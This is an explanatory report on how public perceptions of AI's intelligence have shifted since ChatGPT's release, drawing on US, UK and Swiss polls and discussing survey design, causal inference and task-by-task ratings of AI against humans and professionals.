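# How public views of AI's intelligence have changed since ChatGPT

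## What surveys mean by AI's intelligence, and how they measure it

Perceived intelligence is how clever or capable a person believes artificial intelligence (AI) to be, regardless of its measured performance. Pollsters were already asking Americans about it in 2021, when few people had talked to an AI system. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot (a program that answers in ordinary language). People who had known AI mostly from films and news stories could now ask it questions and judge the answers. ChatGPT and rivals such as Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text.

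Since ChatGPT's release, researchers have tried to find out whether people's estimates of machine intelligence changed, and whether exposure to chatbots caused any change. Exposure includes both using a chatbot and reading, hearing or watching things about AI. Causes are much harder to establish than changes, because chatbots spread while newspapers were covering them heavily, and early users had their own reasons for adopting them.

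### How far chatbots have spread

The Pew Research Center (2026), an American polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 adults in the United States between February 17 and 23, 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% of them use chatbots and 24% do so every day. ChatGPT remains the most common by a wide margin. The share of adults who said they had used it rose from 18% in 2023 to 23% in 2024, 34% in 2025 and 44% in 2026.

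Until 2025 Pew asked whether people had ever used ChatGPT, and in 2026 it asked which chatbots they ever use. Someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and then stopped would count under the old wording but probably not under the new, so if anything the figures understate the growth in use.

The share of adults who have heard or read a lot about AI also rose, from 26% in December 2022 to 48% in 2026, according to *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). Most of that increase had happened by June 2025, when the share was 47%. Between December 2022 and 2026, the share who had heard nothing at all fell from 15% to 3%. Pew took the December 2022 reading within three weeks of ChatGPT's release, so the series has no baseline from before the release.

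Thinking AI is intelligent, liking it and trusting it are separate attitudes that need not change together. In the same 2026 survey, 40% of adults expected AI to affect society badly over the next 20 years and 16% expected it to do good. Adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT (57% against 28%), yet adults under 30 are the most pessimistic age group. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who say AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023 and, after a dip, 39% in 2026, even though the share who say AI drives a car worse than people do fell by seven points over the same period.

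### Five ways of asking how clever AI is

Pollsters and psychologists have measured perceived intelligence in five main ways, which do not always give the same answer.

The most obvious method is to ask people to compare AI directly with humans. YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?*, a July 2026 poll of 1,110 American citizens, asked whether AI can currently think better or worse than the average person. The result was close to a tie, with 33% saying better, 29% worse and 25% about the same, and a margin of error of about four points. Such answers depend as much on what respondents think of the humans as on what they think of AI. AI's lead, meaning the share who said better minus the share who said worse, was 45 points over the average toddler, 27 over the average high school student and one over the average college professor. It was 15 points over Republicans and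 13 over Democrats but only four over the average person, even though most Americans belong or lean to one of the two parties, because each party's supporters rated the other party's supporters low. The results of such a poll can therefore change because people think less of each other, even if their opinion of AI stays the same.

Forecast questions are about whether and when machines will overtake humans. The best-known example is YouGov's *Robot intelligence*, a tracker run twice a year since January 2021 with a little over 1,000 American adults each time. Our World in Data's *Robot intelligence survey* (2026) lists the possible answers: most robots are already more intelligent than humans, robots will be able to become so in the future, robots never will, none of these, or don't know. Because "in the future" has no date, someone who once expected this to happen in a century and now expects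 it next year would pick the same answer both times. The phrase "most robots" is also a problem, because someone who believes the best chatbot is already more intelligent than any human might not agree that most robots are, since robots include machines such as robot vacuum cleaners.

Other surveys define machine intelligence in detail. The Center for the Governance of AI's *High-level machine intelligence*, a survey from several years before ChatGPT, asked Americans to imagine machines that perform almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. These tasks included asking subtle common-sense questions as a travel agent would, but excluded jobs that law or custom reserves for people, such as jury service. Respondents put the probability of such machines arriving within ten years at 54%. This estimate can't be compared directly with the YouGov answers, because it refers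 to a specific period and level of ability, and it relies on respondents having read and kept in mind a paragraph of conditions.

Asking people to rate AI task by task avoids the word "intelligence". In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence*, respondents said how capable AI is now at each of ten jobs compared with "people who do these things professionally", on a scale from much better to much worse. Answers varied widely by job, with 42% rating AI better than professional translators and 11% rating it better than professional therapists. This is the most concrete of the measures, and probably the easiest to check against what AI systems can do. But the pollster picks the tasks, and the answers don't show how a respondent would combine them into an overall view. The comparison group also matters, since a respondent may well think AI translates better than most people but worse than a professional.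 And few respondents can have watched an AI diagnose an illness or conduct therapy, so many of the ratings must rest on hearsay.

Mind-perception scales, which come from psychology, measure how far people credit something with mental abilities such as thinking, planning or feeling. In *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) had American adults rate current AI from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("very much") on thinking analytically, being rational, experiencing emotions and having feelings. Unlike a question about whether AI is "smart", the scale separates intellect from feeling. But it doesn't ask respondents to compare AI with humans, so a rating of 60 for analytical thinking could mean "nearly as good as me" or "fairly good, for a machine". Respondents also saw a definition of robots and AIs as "intelligent entities built by humans" before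 answering, so they had already been told that AI is intelligent.

The last method asks people to describe AI in their own words. For *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked participants "What is the best metaphor for how AI works?" and had them complete the sentence "AI is like ... because ...". They collected nearly 12,000 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024, including calculators, brains, search engines, genies and children. They asked indirectly because people often cannot put their view of a complicated technology into words, or report it wrongly. For example, people may treat a computer as a social being while denying that they do.

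Cheng and colleagues scored people's metaphors for AI on how human-like and how competent they made it seem. To measure human-likeness, they used a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would be more likely than "it" in place of "AI" in each sentence. "He is a teacher" is more natural than "It is a teacher", so the teacher metaphor counts as human-like. To measure competence, they used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. They averaged the embeddings of words that people associate with high competence and subtracted the average for words associated with low competence. They then scored each metaphor from −1 to 1 by how closely its embedding pointed in the resulting direction.

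The method catches things a rating scale would miss, but it scores the speaker's words, and that score may not match the speaker's opinion. One participant compared AI to a copy machine that takes information and tries to replicate it. The metaphor scored on the competent side, though the participant probably didn't mean it as praise. Data collection began in May 2023, so the data don't cover what people said before ChatGPT.

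### Which studies can show a cause

Most polls on AI are repeated cross-sections, in which the pollster asks a new sample the same question each time and compares the totals. Anthis and colleagues used this design when they surveyed 1,232 adults in late 2021 and another 1,169 in spring 2023, excluding anyone who had taken part in the first survey from the second. This design can show that the population's overall view has changed, but not which people changed their minds. If a fifth of people raise their estimate of AI and a fifth lower it, the total stays the same.

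Comparing the 2021 and 2023 surveys also can't show what caused any difference between them. ChatGPT appeared in that period, but a Google engineer also argued publicly in June 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, and prominent academics and executives signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in advanced AI development. Any of these events could have caused it. Few repeated survey questions began before November 2022. Our World in Data (2026) describes two YouGov trackers, the robot question and one about fear of losing work to automation, as among the few sources that allow a comparison over time.

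Comparing users with non-users in a single poll can't show whether using AI changes people's opinion of it. In YouGov's July 2026 data, heavy users were more likely than rare users and non-users to say that AI reasons better than humans. Use may have impressed them, but it is just as possible that people who already thought highly of AI were the ones who started using it (a selection effect). Pew's 2026 survey suggests that this is a serious concern. Among people who do not use chatbots, 45% said a major reason for not using them was that they do not trust them to provide accurate information.

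A panel study goes some way to solving the problem by questioning the same people more than once. Suppose one participant rates AI at 40 out of 100 in March, starts using ChatGPT in April and rates AI at 60 in June, while a similar participant who never starts goes from 40 to 45. The comparison removes whatever was different about the two people all along, such as age or temperament. What it cannot remove is a third thing that happened in April. A new job or an enthusiastic colleague may have both pushed the first person to try ChatGPT and raised that person's opinion of it. (Pollsters also use "panel" for a standing pool of people who have agreed to answer surveys, as in Pew's American Trends Panel. A poll that draws on such a pool is a panel study only if the researchers compare each person's answers over time.)

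Random assignment separates the effect of an AI label from other differences between the people surveyed. In *When AI Does the Work*, Milanova and Wang (2026) showed 1,511 Americans and 2,117 people in the Netherlands the same slogans for public health campaigns, and randomly told each person that either an AI system or a human professional had written them. The two groups were therefore alike on average in every other respect, including those that nobody measured. The group told that AI had written the slogans found the task less meaningful, so the label must have been the reason.

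An experiment on public opinion usually lasts minutes and tests one message or one encounter, and no experiment could have withheld ChatGPT's November 2022 release from half the country. Experiments can therefore identify causes of opinion change on a small scale, but they leave open how much of the national trend those causes explain. Polls cover the whole population over years but provide little evidence about causes.

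### What people have in mind when they hear "AI"

Respondents are probably not judging the same thing from one year to the next, though all of these designs assume they are. Pew's 2026 survey asked an open question about the first type of AI that comes to mind. Chatbots were the most common answer at 29%, counting people who named a brand. Robots and science fiction, including films such as *The Terminator*, made up 8% of answers, images and videos 7%, and generative AI and LLMs 6%. Fewer than one in 200 people thought first of driverless cars.

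Pew had never asked this before, so there is no earlier American figure for comparison. The closest comparison is *Scary Robots*, a UK survey from before ChatGPT that asked people "How would you describe Artificial Intelligence to a friend?" A quarter of them thought AI meant robots, and 42% gave a plausible definition. Pew surveyed a different country and asked for the first example that came to mind, not a description. Still, the drop from 25% to 8% is large enough to suggest that people now associate AI less with robots and more with chatbots.

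Pollsters' definitions have also become outdated. Until 2025 Pew introduced its awareness question by explaining that AI learns tasks humans typically do, "for instance recognizing speech or pictures", and in 2026 it dropped the explanation. The Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), another British survey, began fieldwork two weeks before ChatGPT's release. When the institute published the results, it warned that they described attitudes from before the surge of interest.

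Survey ratings of AI can change because people picture something different when they hear the word, even if no one's opinion of any particular system has changed. Someone who pictured the Terminator in 2021 and ChatGPT in 2026 may rate "AI" lower the second time while thinking no less of either. The survey by Anthis and colleagues lends this some support, since its 2023 respondents rated LLMs lower than robots and AIs in general on all four mental abilities. Someone who used to picture a voice assistant that misheard song titles may instead rate AI higher the second time.

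### The AI effect

People may also change what they mean by "intelligent". In what is called the AI effect, people stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) pairs this with its opposite, the ELIZA effect, which is the tendency to see intelligence in a computer's behaviour where there may be none. The mathematician Alan Turing had noticed both by 1948, when he wrote that we are little tempted to see intelligence in a thing whose behaviour we can explain and predict. In *Adages and Coinages*, the computer scientist Larry Tesler gives his wording from about 1970 as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet", which others had misquoted as a remark about artificial intelligence.

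The historian Pamela McCorduck described a chorus of critics who answered each advance in AI with "that's not thinking", and she came close to treating their response as plain prejudice. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) supports a better defence of the critics. It points out that we can infer general intelligence from a human's skill at chess, because a human has to use general abilities to learn the game. We can't infer it from a machine's skill, because its builders may have given it the ability to play chess and nothing else. On this view, people who withdraw the word "intelligent" after a machine succeeds at a task are correcting an earlier mistake about what the task proved.

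Whoever is right, the share of poll respondents who call AI more intelligent than humans can stay flat through years of rapid progress if respondents raise their standard for intelligence as fast as AI improves. Ratings of AI on specific tasks should be less affected, because translating a document is the same job whether or not people think it takes intelligence.

*In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes a study in which the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin tested whether reading about AI changes what people consider essential to being human. They listed ten attributes that AI shares with humans, such as using logic and language, and ten that are distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour or holding beliefs. About 800 people read an article on either the AI revolution or the remarkable qualities of trees, then rated how essential each attribute is to being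 human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctively human attributes as more essential than the tree readers did. Santoro and Monin had also expected them to rate logic and the other shared abilities as less essential, but they did not. The participants were judging what makes someone human, and a person can consider logic essential to that while denying that a chatbot has any.

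## Polls that repeat the same question

Showing that ChatGPT changed people's view of machine intelligence requires answers to the same question from before and after its release in November 2022. The few questions that pollsters began asking early enough were mostly about robots or an imagined future AI, because in 2018 or 2021 there was no chatbot that nearly everyone had heard of.

### Expectations before ChatGPT

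The most detailed early American baseline dates from 2018, when Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 adults about high-level machine intelligence for the Center for the Governance of AI. The median forecast was a 54% chance that it would arrive by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. Zhang and Dafoe also combined the individual forecasts into a single curve, using the method an earlier team had applied to a 2016 survey of AI researchers. The public's curve reached 50% in 2026, and the researchers' curve in 2061.

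The AI researchers had used a stricter definition, which required machines to beat all humans at every task. Zhang and Dafoe doubted that this explained the 35-year gap. In a 2017 pilot, they had asked a different group of Americans about AI with the intelligence of an average person, and the median forecasts were again early, with a 44% chance by 2027 and 62% by 2037. A median this close to 50% may partly reflect people who had no idea and answered fifty-fifty. But the forecasts rose steadily for later dates, so most respondents at least distinguished between ten years and fifty.

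Despite their high expectations, these people were not enthusiastic. About 34% expected high-level machine intelligence to harm humanity on balance, including 12% who thought it could be extremely bad, possibly causing extinction. Just over a quarter expected it to do good. While 31% supported developing it, 27% were opposed.

Americans therefore expected capable machines soon, and had mixed feelings about them, four years before most of them could try one. That left less room for ChatGPT to raise expectations. Answers to a looser question from the research firm Public First are consistent with this. In 2024, 55% of Americans expected AI to be as intelligent as humans before 2040, compared with 56% a year earlier. In the United Kingdom, the share fell from 49% to 47%. Both comparisons begin after ChatGPT's release, though, so they would not show a jump in its first weeks.

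### The robot question

Our World in Data's *Robots smarter than humans now* (2026) lists eleven waves of YouGov's American robot tracker between January 7, 2021 and December 31, 2025. Four waves predate ChatGPT, the last from June 30, 2022. The next wave is from January 5, 2023, five weeks after the release.

Polls of about 1,000 people can detect only large changes. YouGov gives a margin of error of four points for a poll of 1,132 people, so the margin for a difference between two such polls is five to six points. If the true share who think robots already surpass humans rose by one point every wave, it would take three years for the rise to exceed that margin. Changes within age groups are harder to detect because a poll of this size includes fewer than 300 people under 30, whose answers can differ by ten points from one wave to the next by chance.

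The British version surveys about 2,000 adults in each wave, according to YouGov's *How intelligent Brits think robots are*, so its estimates are somewhat more precise. TruePublica's *How intelligent do Brits think robots are* (2023) reported the tracker's results that October. Half of Britons thought robots would be able to become more intelligent than humans in the future, 19% thought they never would and 18% did not know. The remaining 13% must include both those who thought most robots were already more intelligent and those who rejected every statement.

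In an earlier British poll, YouGov found that 21% of people thought robots had already overtaken humans in intelligence, 38% thought they would in time and 20% doubted they ever would. Younger people were the most likely to think robots were already ahead, at 26%, compared with 18% of people aged 55 and over. If YouGov worded the two polls alike, the share of Britons who thought robots were already ahead fell from about a fifth to an eighth or less, while the share who expected it later rose by 12 points. This is odd, because conversational AI reached the general public during that period.

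The word "robots" may explain some of it. In *Scary Robots*, a quarter of Britons took AI to mean robots, so for them a question about robots was a question about AI. Someone who now thinks of chatbots first has less reason to think of AI when a pollster mentions robots. Although its wording hasn't changed, the tracker may now measure opinions of AI less and opinions of machines with bodies more. That would hold down the share who say robots are already ahead, however clever people think chatbots are.

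However, the belief that computers are smarter than humans is twice as common among Americans as it was in 2022, according to a headline that accompanies YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect on…* (2026). That could be a rise from 10% to 20% or from 30% to 60%, so it is hard to tell from the headline how common the view is. But the doubling does suggest that opinion of machines without bodies rose over a period that includes ChatGPT's release.

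Pollsters could measure the effect of the word by varying it at random. Zhang and Dafoe did this in 2018 for a question about regulation, reported in *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Each respondent saw one of three statements, saying that "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots" require careful management. If YouGov split a single wave of its tracker in the same way, the differences between the groups would show how much the answers depend on the word.

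### Belief in AGI on either side of the release

Jason Jones and Steven Skiena of Stony Brook University asked people about artificial general intelligence (AGI) before and after ChatGPT's release, without mentioning robots. They described AGI as a computer system able to perform any intellectual task a human can. *Attitudes Toward Artificial General Intelligence* (Jones and Skiena, 2024) measured agreement with three statements: that AGI is possible to build, that people should build it, and that it should have the same rights as a human being.

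One study surveyed nearly 500 American adults in March 2021 and a separate group of nearly 500 in April 2023. Belief that AGI is achievable rose by a statistically significant amount. Most respondents in 2021 already opposed giving AGI human rights, and that opposition grew. Support for building AGI was weak in both years and did not change significantly.

The university's account, *What does the American public really think of AI?*, explains a serious weakness in the comparison. Jones and Skiena recruited the first group through Google Surveys, which Google closed in late 2022, and the second through Prolific, a website where people take research surveys for pay. If Prolific's users know more about computing than the general public, they might already have thought AGI achievable in 2021, in which case the change of website would explain the rise.

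The other two answers are some evidence that the rise in belief in AGI did not come from a change of sample. If the 2023 sample had simply been friendlier to AI, it should have been more in favor of building AGI and giving it rights, but it was not more in favor of either. However, people who know a lot about computers might well think that AGI is possible and that giving it rights is silly, so a change of sample could still produce this pattern. At most, the two surveys show that belief in AGI probably rose from before ChatGPT's release to after it, by an amount that is hard to determine. Jones and Skiena planned to repeat the survey in spring 2024 with the 2023 method, which would help with later comparisons but not with the comparison to 2021.

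### Expectations since 2023

The trend after ChatGPT's release is clearer and runs in the opposite direction. In *How likely do you think it is that artificial intelligence (AI) will…* (2023), YouGov asked 20,810 American adults about AI overtaking human intelligence on April 3, 2023. It repeated the question in March 2025 and, in *AI* (2026), between March 31 and April 2, 2026.

| Will AI eventually become more intelligent than people? | April 2023 | March 2025 | Spring 2026 |
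|---|---|---|---|
| It already is | 6% | 13% | 10% |
| Very likely | 27% | 25% | 20% |
| Somewhat likely | 30% | 22% | 24% |
| Not very likely | 14% | 15% | 13% |
| Not likely at all | 9% | 9% | 14% |
| Not sure | 15% | 17% | 19% |
| Number of respondents | 20,810 | 1,132 | 1,099 |

The share who thought AI already was more intelligent than people, or was likely to become so, fell from 63% in 2023 to 60% in March 2025 and then to 54%. The 2023 figures assume that "it already is" came next to last in YouGov's list of results. If it came first, as in the later polls, the 2023 total was 71%. The drop after March 2025 is only just larger than sampling error could produce, but the drop since 2023 is too large to be sampling error.

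Some of the fall may still come from differences in how YouGov ran the polls. The 2023 poll covered all adults, while the later ones covered only citizens. In 2026, YouGov also asked the question after respondents had compared AI with professionals on two long lists of tasks, including surgery, therapy and stand-up comedy. Respondents who had just rated AI poorly on some of these tasks might be less inclined to predict that it will become smarter than humans.

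A second repeated question shows the same decline. In June 2023, YouGov's *Views on AI* (2023) asked 2,000 citizens how AI would compare with professionals at 30 tasks "a decade from now", with each person rating 15. YouGov asked again about 19 of those tasks in 2026. The share who expected AI to be better than the professionals fell on all 19, by about five points on average. It went from 55% to 45% for translating languages, from 30% to 20% for customer service and from 30% to 22% for driving. Several of the drops are too small to mean much alone, and since each person rated many tasks, they are not 19 independent results. But the second group was forecasting for 2036 and the first for 2033, so the forecasts should have gone up if nothing else had changed, because AI had three more years to improve.

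Respondents may not have meant these forecasts literally. In the 2026 poll, 47% said that AI already translates better than professionals do, yet only 45% said it would do so in ten years. Since hardly anyone can expect AI to get worse at translation, answers about the distant future probably reflect people's general mood about AI as well as their judgement of what it will be able to do.

Other answers in the 2025 and 2026 polls support that reading. The share who trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to provide accurate information was 48% in 2025 and 47% in 2026, while the share using AI tools at least weekly rose from 28% to 37%. Trust should have dropped if people had lowered their forecasts because they had used AI and found it unreliable. The share at least somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race rose from 37% to 45%, though people who had merely become less impressed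 with AI should have become less afraid of it. Growing dislike of AI better explains both the lower forecasts and the greater fear, although polls of separate samples cannot show that the same people changed on both questions.

Age differences in the 2026 forecasts were modest. About 61% of people aged 45 to 64 thought AI already was or would probably become more intelligent than people, compared with 51% of those under 30 and 49% of those aged 65 and over. Young people were not especially impressed, although they had been in the earlier British robot poll. Although forecasts have fallen, YouGov found in July 2026 that slightly more Americans said AI thinks better than the average person than said it thinks worse.

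### Approval over the same years

The share of Gallup respondents who said AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. In the 2026 poll, 52% said it does equal amounts of harm and good, and 9% said it does more good. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026, after two years of slow improvement.

A daily survey can show when opinion turned, which three yearly readings cannot. Since April 18, 2024, Jones has asked eleven Prolific users a day how far they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence" (*Support for AI Development*, 2024, updated June 2026). The survey had 8,551 answers by the end of May 2026. On a scale from −3 to +3, average support fell from 0.99 over the first 30 days to 0.46 over the last 30.

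Any one day's figure is very noisy, so Jones fitted two straight lines to the whole series and used the data to estimate the date where they meet. The estimate was April 18, 2025, with a standard error of 19 days. Support rose by about 0.4 points a year before then and fell by about one point a year afterwards. Jones calls the analysis speculative, but the date agrees with Gallup's low point for "more harm than good" in 2025.

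An older series gives context for the fall. Between 2020 and 2022, Jones ran a weekly survey that asked how much people opposed or supported developing AI, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average on April 14, 2022 was 4.48, about half a point above neutral. Support in May 2026 was also about half a point above neutral. The statement and the scale had changed, so the match may be partly coincidence, but it gives little reason to think that support for AI changed greatly in either direction during ChatGPT's first three and a half years.

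Answers to YouGov's question on whether AI will be good for society changed more within some age groups than overall. The share expecting positive effects was 29% in March 2025 and 31% in spring 2026, while the share expecting negative effects rose from 40% to 46%. The negative share rose from 26% to 44% among people under 30 and fell from 54% to 44% among people aged 65 and over. Each of these groups had only 200 to 300 people, so the exact sizes of the changes are unreliable, but two other pollsters also found young people becoming more negative. In Gallup's polls, the share of adults under 30 who said AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. Jones found that older people supported AI development more than younger people did, by a margin that grew over time.

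People under 30 went from the most hopeful age group to one of the most pessimistic within about a year. Their forecasts about AI's intelligence in spring 2026 were close to everyone else's, which suggests that they did not become pessimistic because they saw AI's intelligence differently. Over three years, Gallup found Americans increasingly likely to see AI as about as good as people at giving financial and medical advice, while the harm figure was the same at the end as at the start.

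People who believe AI is better than a human at a task may still not want to rely on it alone. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Even then, 81% would prefer a combination of the two, 14% would rely only on the human and 3% only on the AI. Since the AI's greater accuracy was a premise of the question, doubts about its competence should not explain these answers.

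### The Swiss before-and-after study

The clearest European comparison comes from Switzerland. For *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), Baumann, Urman and colleagues surveyed 1,514 people in January and February 2022 and 1,488 in July and August 2023. They used the same survey company, quotas and definition of AI both times, avoiding the change of method that weakens Jones and Skiena's comparison.

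Their questions covered seven decisions: spotting fake news on a social network, setting an insurance premium, granting a loan, making a diagnosis, choosing whom to interview for a job, ending a medical treatment and releasing a prisoner. Respondents rated how acceptable it would be for an AI system to make each decision. They also chose which of four arrangements was best: AI alone, AI with a human checking, a human with AI advice, or a human alone.

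Averaged over the seven decisions, the share of "not acceptable at all" answers rose from 23.9% to 30.1%, and the share of "definitely acceptable" answers fell from 13.1% to 10.5%. Support for leaving the decision to a human alone rose from 18.0% to 25.5%. Most of that rise was matched by a drop in support for having AI decide and a human check, from 30.0% to 26.1%. Support for letting AI decide alone was already low and fell from 7.9% to 6.7%.

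These results show that willingness to let AI make decisions fell during a period when, if Jones and Skiena's American results are right, belief in what AI could one day do was rising. They don't measure how intelligent people think AI is, because a person can think AI excellent at predicting reoffending and still object to its deciding who leaves prison. Baumann and colleagues also told respondents to think about AI systems in use today and to set aside fictional ones that surpass human intelligence, such as Skynet from the *Terminator* films.

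By the second survey, 45% of the Swiss sample had some first-hand experience of ChatGPT. In all, 14.8% used it regularly and 30.1% had tried it without continuing. Another 32.2% had read about it but never tried it, 19.3% had heard of it without looking into it, and 3.6% had not heard of it.

The surveys don't establish that ChatGPT caused the fall in acceptance. Baumann and colleagues frame their study around the generative AI boom but claim only an association. The surveys were seventeen months apart, and other things changed in that period. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion appeared around the same time as ChatGPT, AI's share of Swiss news coverage grew steeply, and members of parliament raised the subject far more often. Everyone in Switzerland experienced these changes together, so there is no comparison group to show how opinion would have changed without ChatGPT. The survey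 also asked about decisions such as loans and parole, which don't resemble what people mostly used ChatGPT for in 2023. For their use of ChatGPT to explain the fall, bad experiences with tasks such as writing essays would have to have affected their views on those decisions.

Personal use is an especially doubtful explanation for the whole change. If only the 45% who had tried ChatGPT had changed their minds, "not acceptable at all" answers would have had to rise by about 14 points in that group to lift the overall figure by six. Acceptance also stayed fairly stable among university graduates, who were probably more likely to have tried ChatGPT, and fell among people with less education. That pattern would make more sense if news and conversation had caused much of the change. Comparing people in the second survey who had and had not tried ChatGPT would not show whether using it changed their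 views, because of the selection effect.

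## What people think AI can do, task by task

People's views of AI's ability vary widely by task, which a single question about whether AI is smarter than people doesn't show. Among Americans who gave YouGov an opinion in spring 2026, most thought AI was better than professional translators, and most thought it was worse than professional therapists. The gap between those ratings is several times larger than most changes pollsters have found when repeating a question.

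### Comparing AI with particular people

In YouGov's July 2026 poll, 33% of Americans said AI was better at thinking than the average person and 29% said it was worse. The gap depended heavily on the human in the comparison. AI led a toddler by 45 points, an elementary school student by 40, and a computer programmer by only two.

A lead of 45 points over a toddler is oddly small. Even if everyone had answered "better" or "worse", at most 73% could have said "better", so over a quarter of Americans did not say that AI thinks better than a toddler. Some of them were probably unsure or careless. Others may believe that machines don't think at all, and so would answer "worse" whichever human AI was compared with.

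The poll also asked respondents to compare AI with 13 well-known people and with themselves. The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson was the only one of the 14 whom more respondents placed above AI (27%) than below it (23%). On balance, Americans rated AI's thinking above their own.

Politicians did much worse than Tyson. AI thinks better than Donald Trump according to 52% of respondents, and worse according to 19%. The figures were 51% and 17% for Joe Biden, 45% and 22% for Kamala Harris, 43% and 19% for JD Vance, and 37% and 27% for Barack Obama. AI's leads over Trump (33 points) and Biden (34 points) were larger than its 27-point lead over an average high school student, though few respondents can have literally meant that either president thinks worse than the student.

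Democrats were more likely than Republicans to rate AI above Trump, Vance and Elon Musk, while Republicans were more likely to rate it above everyone else on the list. Among Republicans, AI led against everyone except Musk, while among Democrats it did not lead against Obama, Tyson or Bill Gates. There was a similar partisan split when people compared AI with ordinary Republicans and Democrats.

Republicans also use AI more than Democrats do and are more hopeful about its effects on society, so their higher ratings may partly reflect approval of AI. A single poll cannot separate what people think of Trump, how much they like AI and how capable they think it is. Repeating the poll with the same list would help. If AI's ratings rose relative to toddlers, programmers and presidents alike, the most likely cause would be a change in opinion about AI.

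YouGov also asked people to compare AI with humans on three kinds of question. AI did best on questions that require factual knowledge, where 44% rated it better than humans and 18% worse. On complex reasoning, 33% rated it better and 28% worse, and on creativity, 25% rated it better and 37% worse. The reasoning result is almost identical to the one comparing AI's thinking with the average person's, which suggests that respondents took "thinking" to mean something close to reasoning.

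### Ratings against professionals

People rate AI lower when they compare it with professionals. In spring 2026, YouGov asked about AI's current ability at 22 tasks, with each person rating 15. People who thought AI was better than professionals outnumbered those who thought it was worse on only four tasks: translating languages (47% to 19%), creating software (34% to 24%), predicting the weather (33% to 22%) and recommending content to suit a person's tastes (31% to 27%). AI was most often rated worse at making complex ethical decisions (58%), judging court cases (57%), and therapy and stand-up comedy (55% each).

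The order was much the same three years earlier. When YouGov asked in June 2023 what AI would do better than professionals in ten years, translation, weather forecasting and tech support came top, and caring for children or elderly people came last at 12%. People seem to credit AI with technical skill but doubt its judgement and feeling. Driving is a technical skill that doesn't fit this pattern, since 54% of Americans in spring 2026 thought AI was worse at it than professional drivers.

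*What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Wride and colleagues, 2023) reports a poll, taken four months after ChatGPT's release, that asked 2,052 American adults which abilities AI already had at a human level. Only 54% thought it could play chess that well, although IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in the 1990s. About 38% thought it could write computer programs, 27% invent a funny joke and 15% provide therapy. Yet when the pollsters asked which creature's intelligence was closest to that of the most advanced AI, the most common answer was a human adult, at 29%, while 10% chose a dog. Many of the people who gave a high overall estimate must have known little about the particular skills behind it.

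### Whether the ratings have moved

YouGov has asked Americans its question about the next decade four times, including in March 2024 (*Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, 2024). It has asked about AI's current ability twice, in August 2025 and spring 2026. The table shows the share who rated AI better than professionals. Each figure is the sum of two rounded percentages, so it can be off by one percentage point.

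| Task | In ten years (June 2023) | In ten years (March 2024) | In ten years (Aug. 2025) | In ten years (spring 2026) | Now (Aug. 2025) | Now (spring 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 55% | 57% | 57% | 45% | 42% | 47% |
| Creating software | 42% | 44% | 44% | 37% | 29% | 34% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 37% | 31% | 32% | 31% | 20% | 22% |
| Conducting scientific research | 36% | 33% | 34% | 28% | 24% | 26% |
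| Providing customer service | 30% | 24% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 18% |
| Driving cars | 30% | 22% | 23% | 22% | 16% | 14% |
| Conducting therapy | 16% | 11% | 16% | 14% | 11% | 10% |

Forecasts have fallen since 2023, but at different times for different tasks. Expectations for driving, diagnosis and customer service dropped by six to eight points in the first nine months. Those for translation and software held steady until August 2025, then fell by 12 points for translation and seven for software. The later drop may be partly due to the order of the questions. YouGov asked about the next decade before the present in August 2025, and reversed the order in spring 2026.

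By contrast, the share of people who rated AI as currently better than professionals rose slightly, by about two percentage points on average across the ten tasks in both polls. No single rise was larger than the sampling error, and the shares for driving and therapy fell.

The Pew Research Center's results suggest that this flatness goes back further. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Pew asked a representative sample of adults in August 2024 whether AI today would do eight jobs better or worse than "people whose job it is". About 11% thought it would make better hiring decisions, 14% that it would write better songs and 19% that it would write better news stories. YouGov's figures for the closest tasks in spring 2026 were 12%, 14% and 20%. The two pollsters used different answer scales, so a difference of a few points would mean nothing, but a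 large change in opinion should have shown up.

Between 2023 and 2026, the share of Gallup's respondents who said AI does worse than people fell by six points for financial advice and five for medical advice, almost as much as it fell for driving. More people said "about the same" instead. The share who said AI does better rose only for helping students with homework, from 26% to 29%. Opinions of AI's hiring recommendations did not change.

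### AI experts and the public

In 2024, Pew asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts the same eight questions. It defined experts as people living in the United States who had been authors or presenters at an AI conference in 2023 or 2024.

| Job | Public: AI better | Public: AI worse | Experts: AI better | Experts: AI worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving someone somewhere | 19% | 37% | 51% | 26% |
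| Customer service | 19% | 47% | 42% | 38% |
| Medical diagnosis | 26% | 33% | 41% | 31% |
| Deciding who gets a loan | 19% | 39% | 41% | 31% |
| Writing a news story | 19% | 41% | 33% | 47% |
| Deciding who gets parole | 10% | 49% | 20% | 48% |
| Making a hiring decision | 11% | 51% | 19% | 55% |
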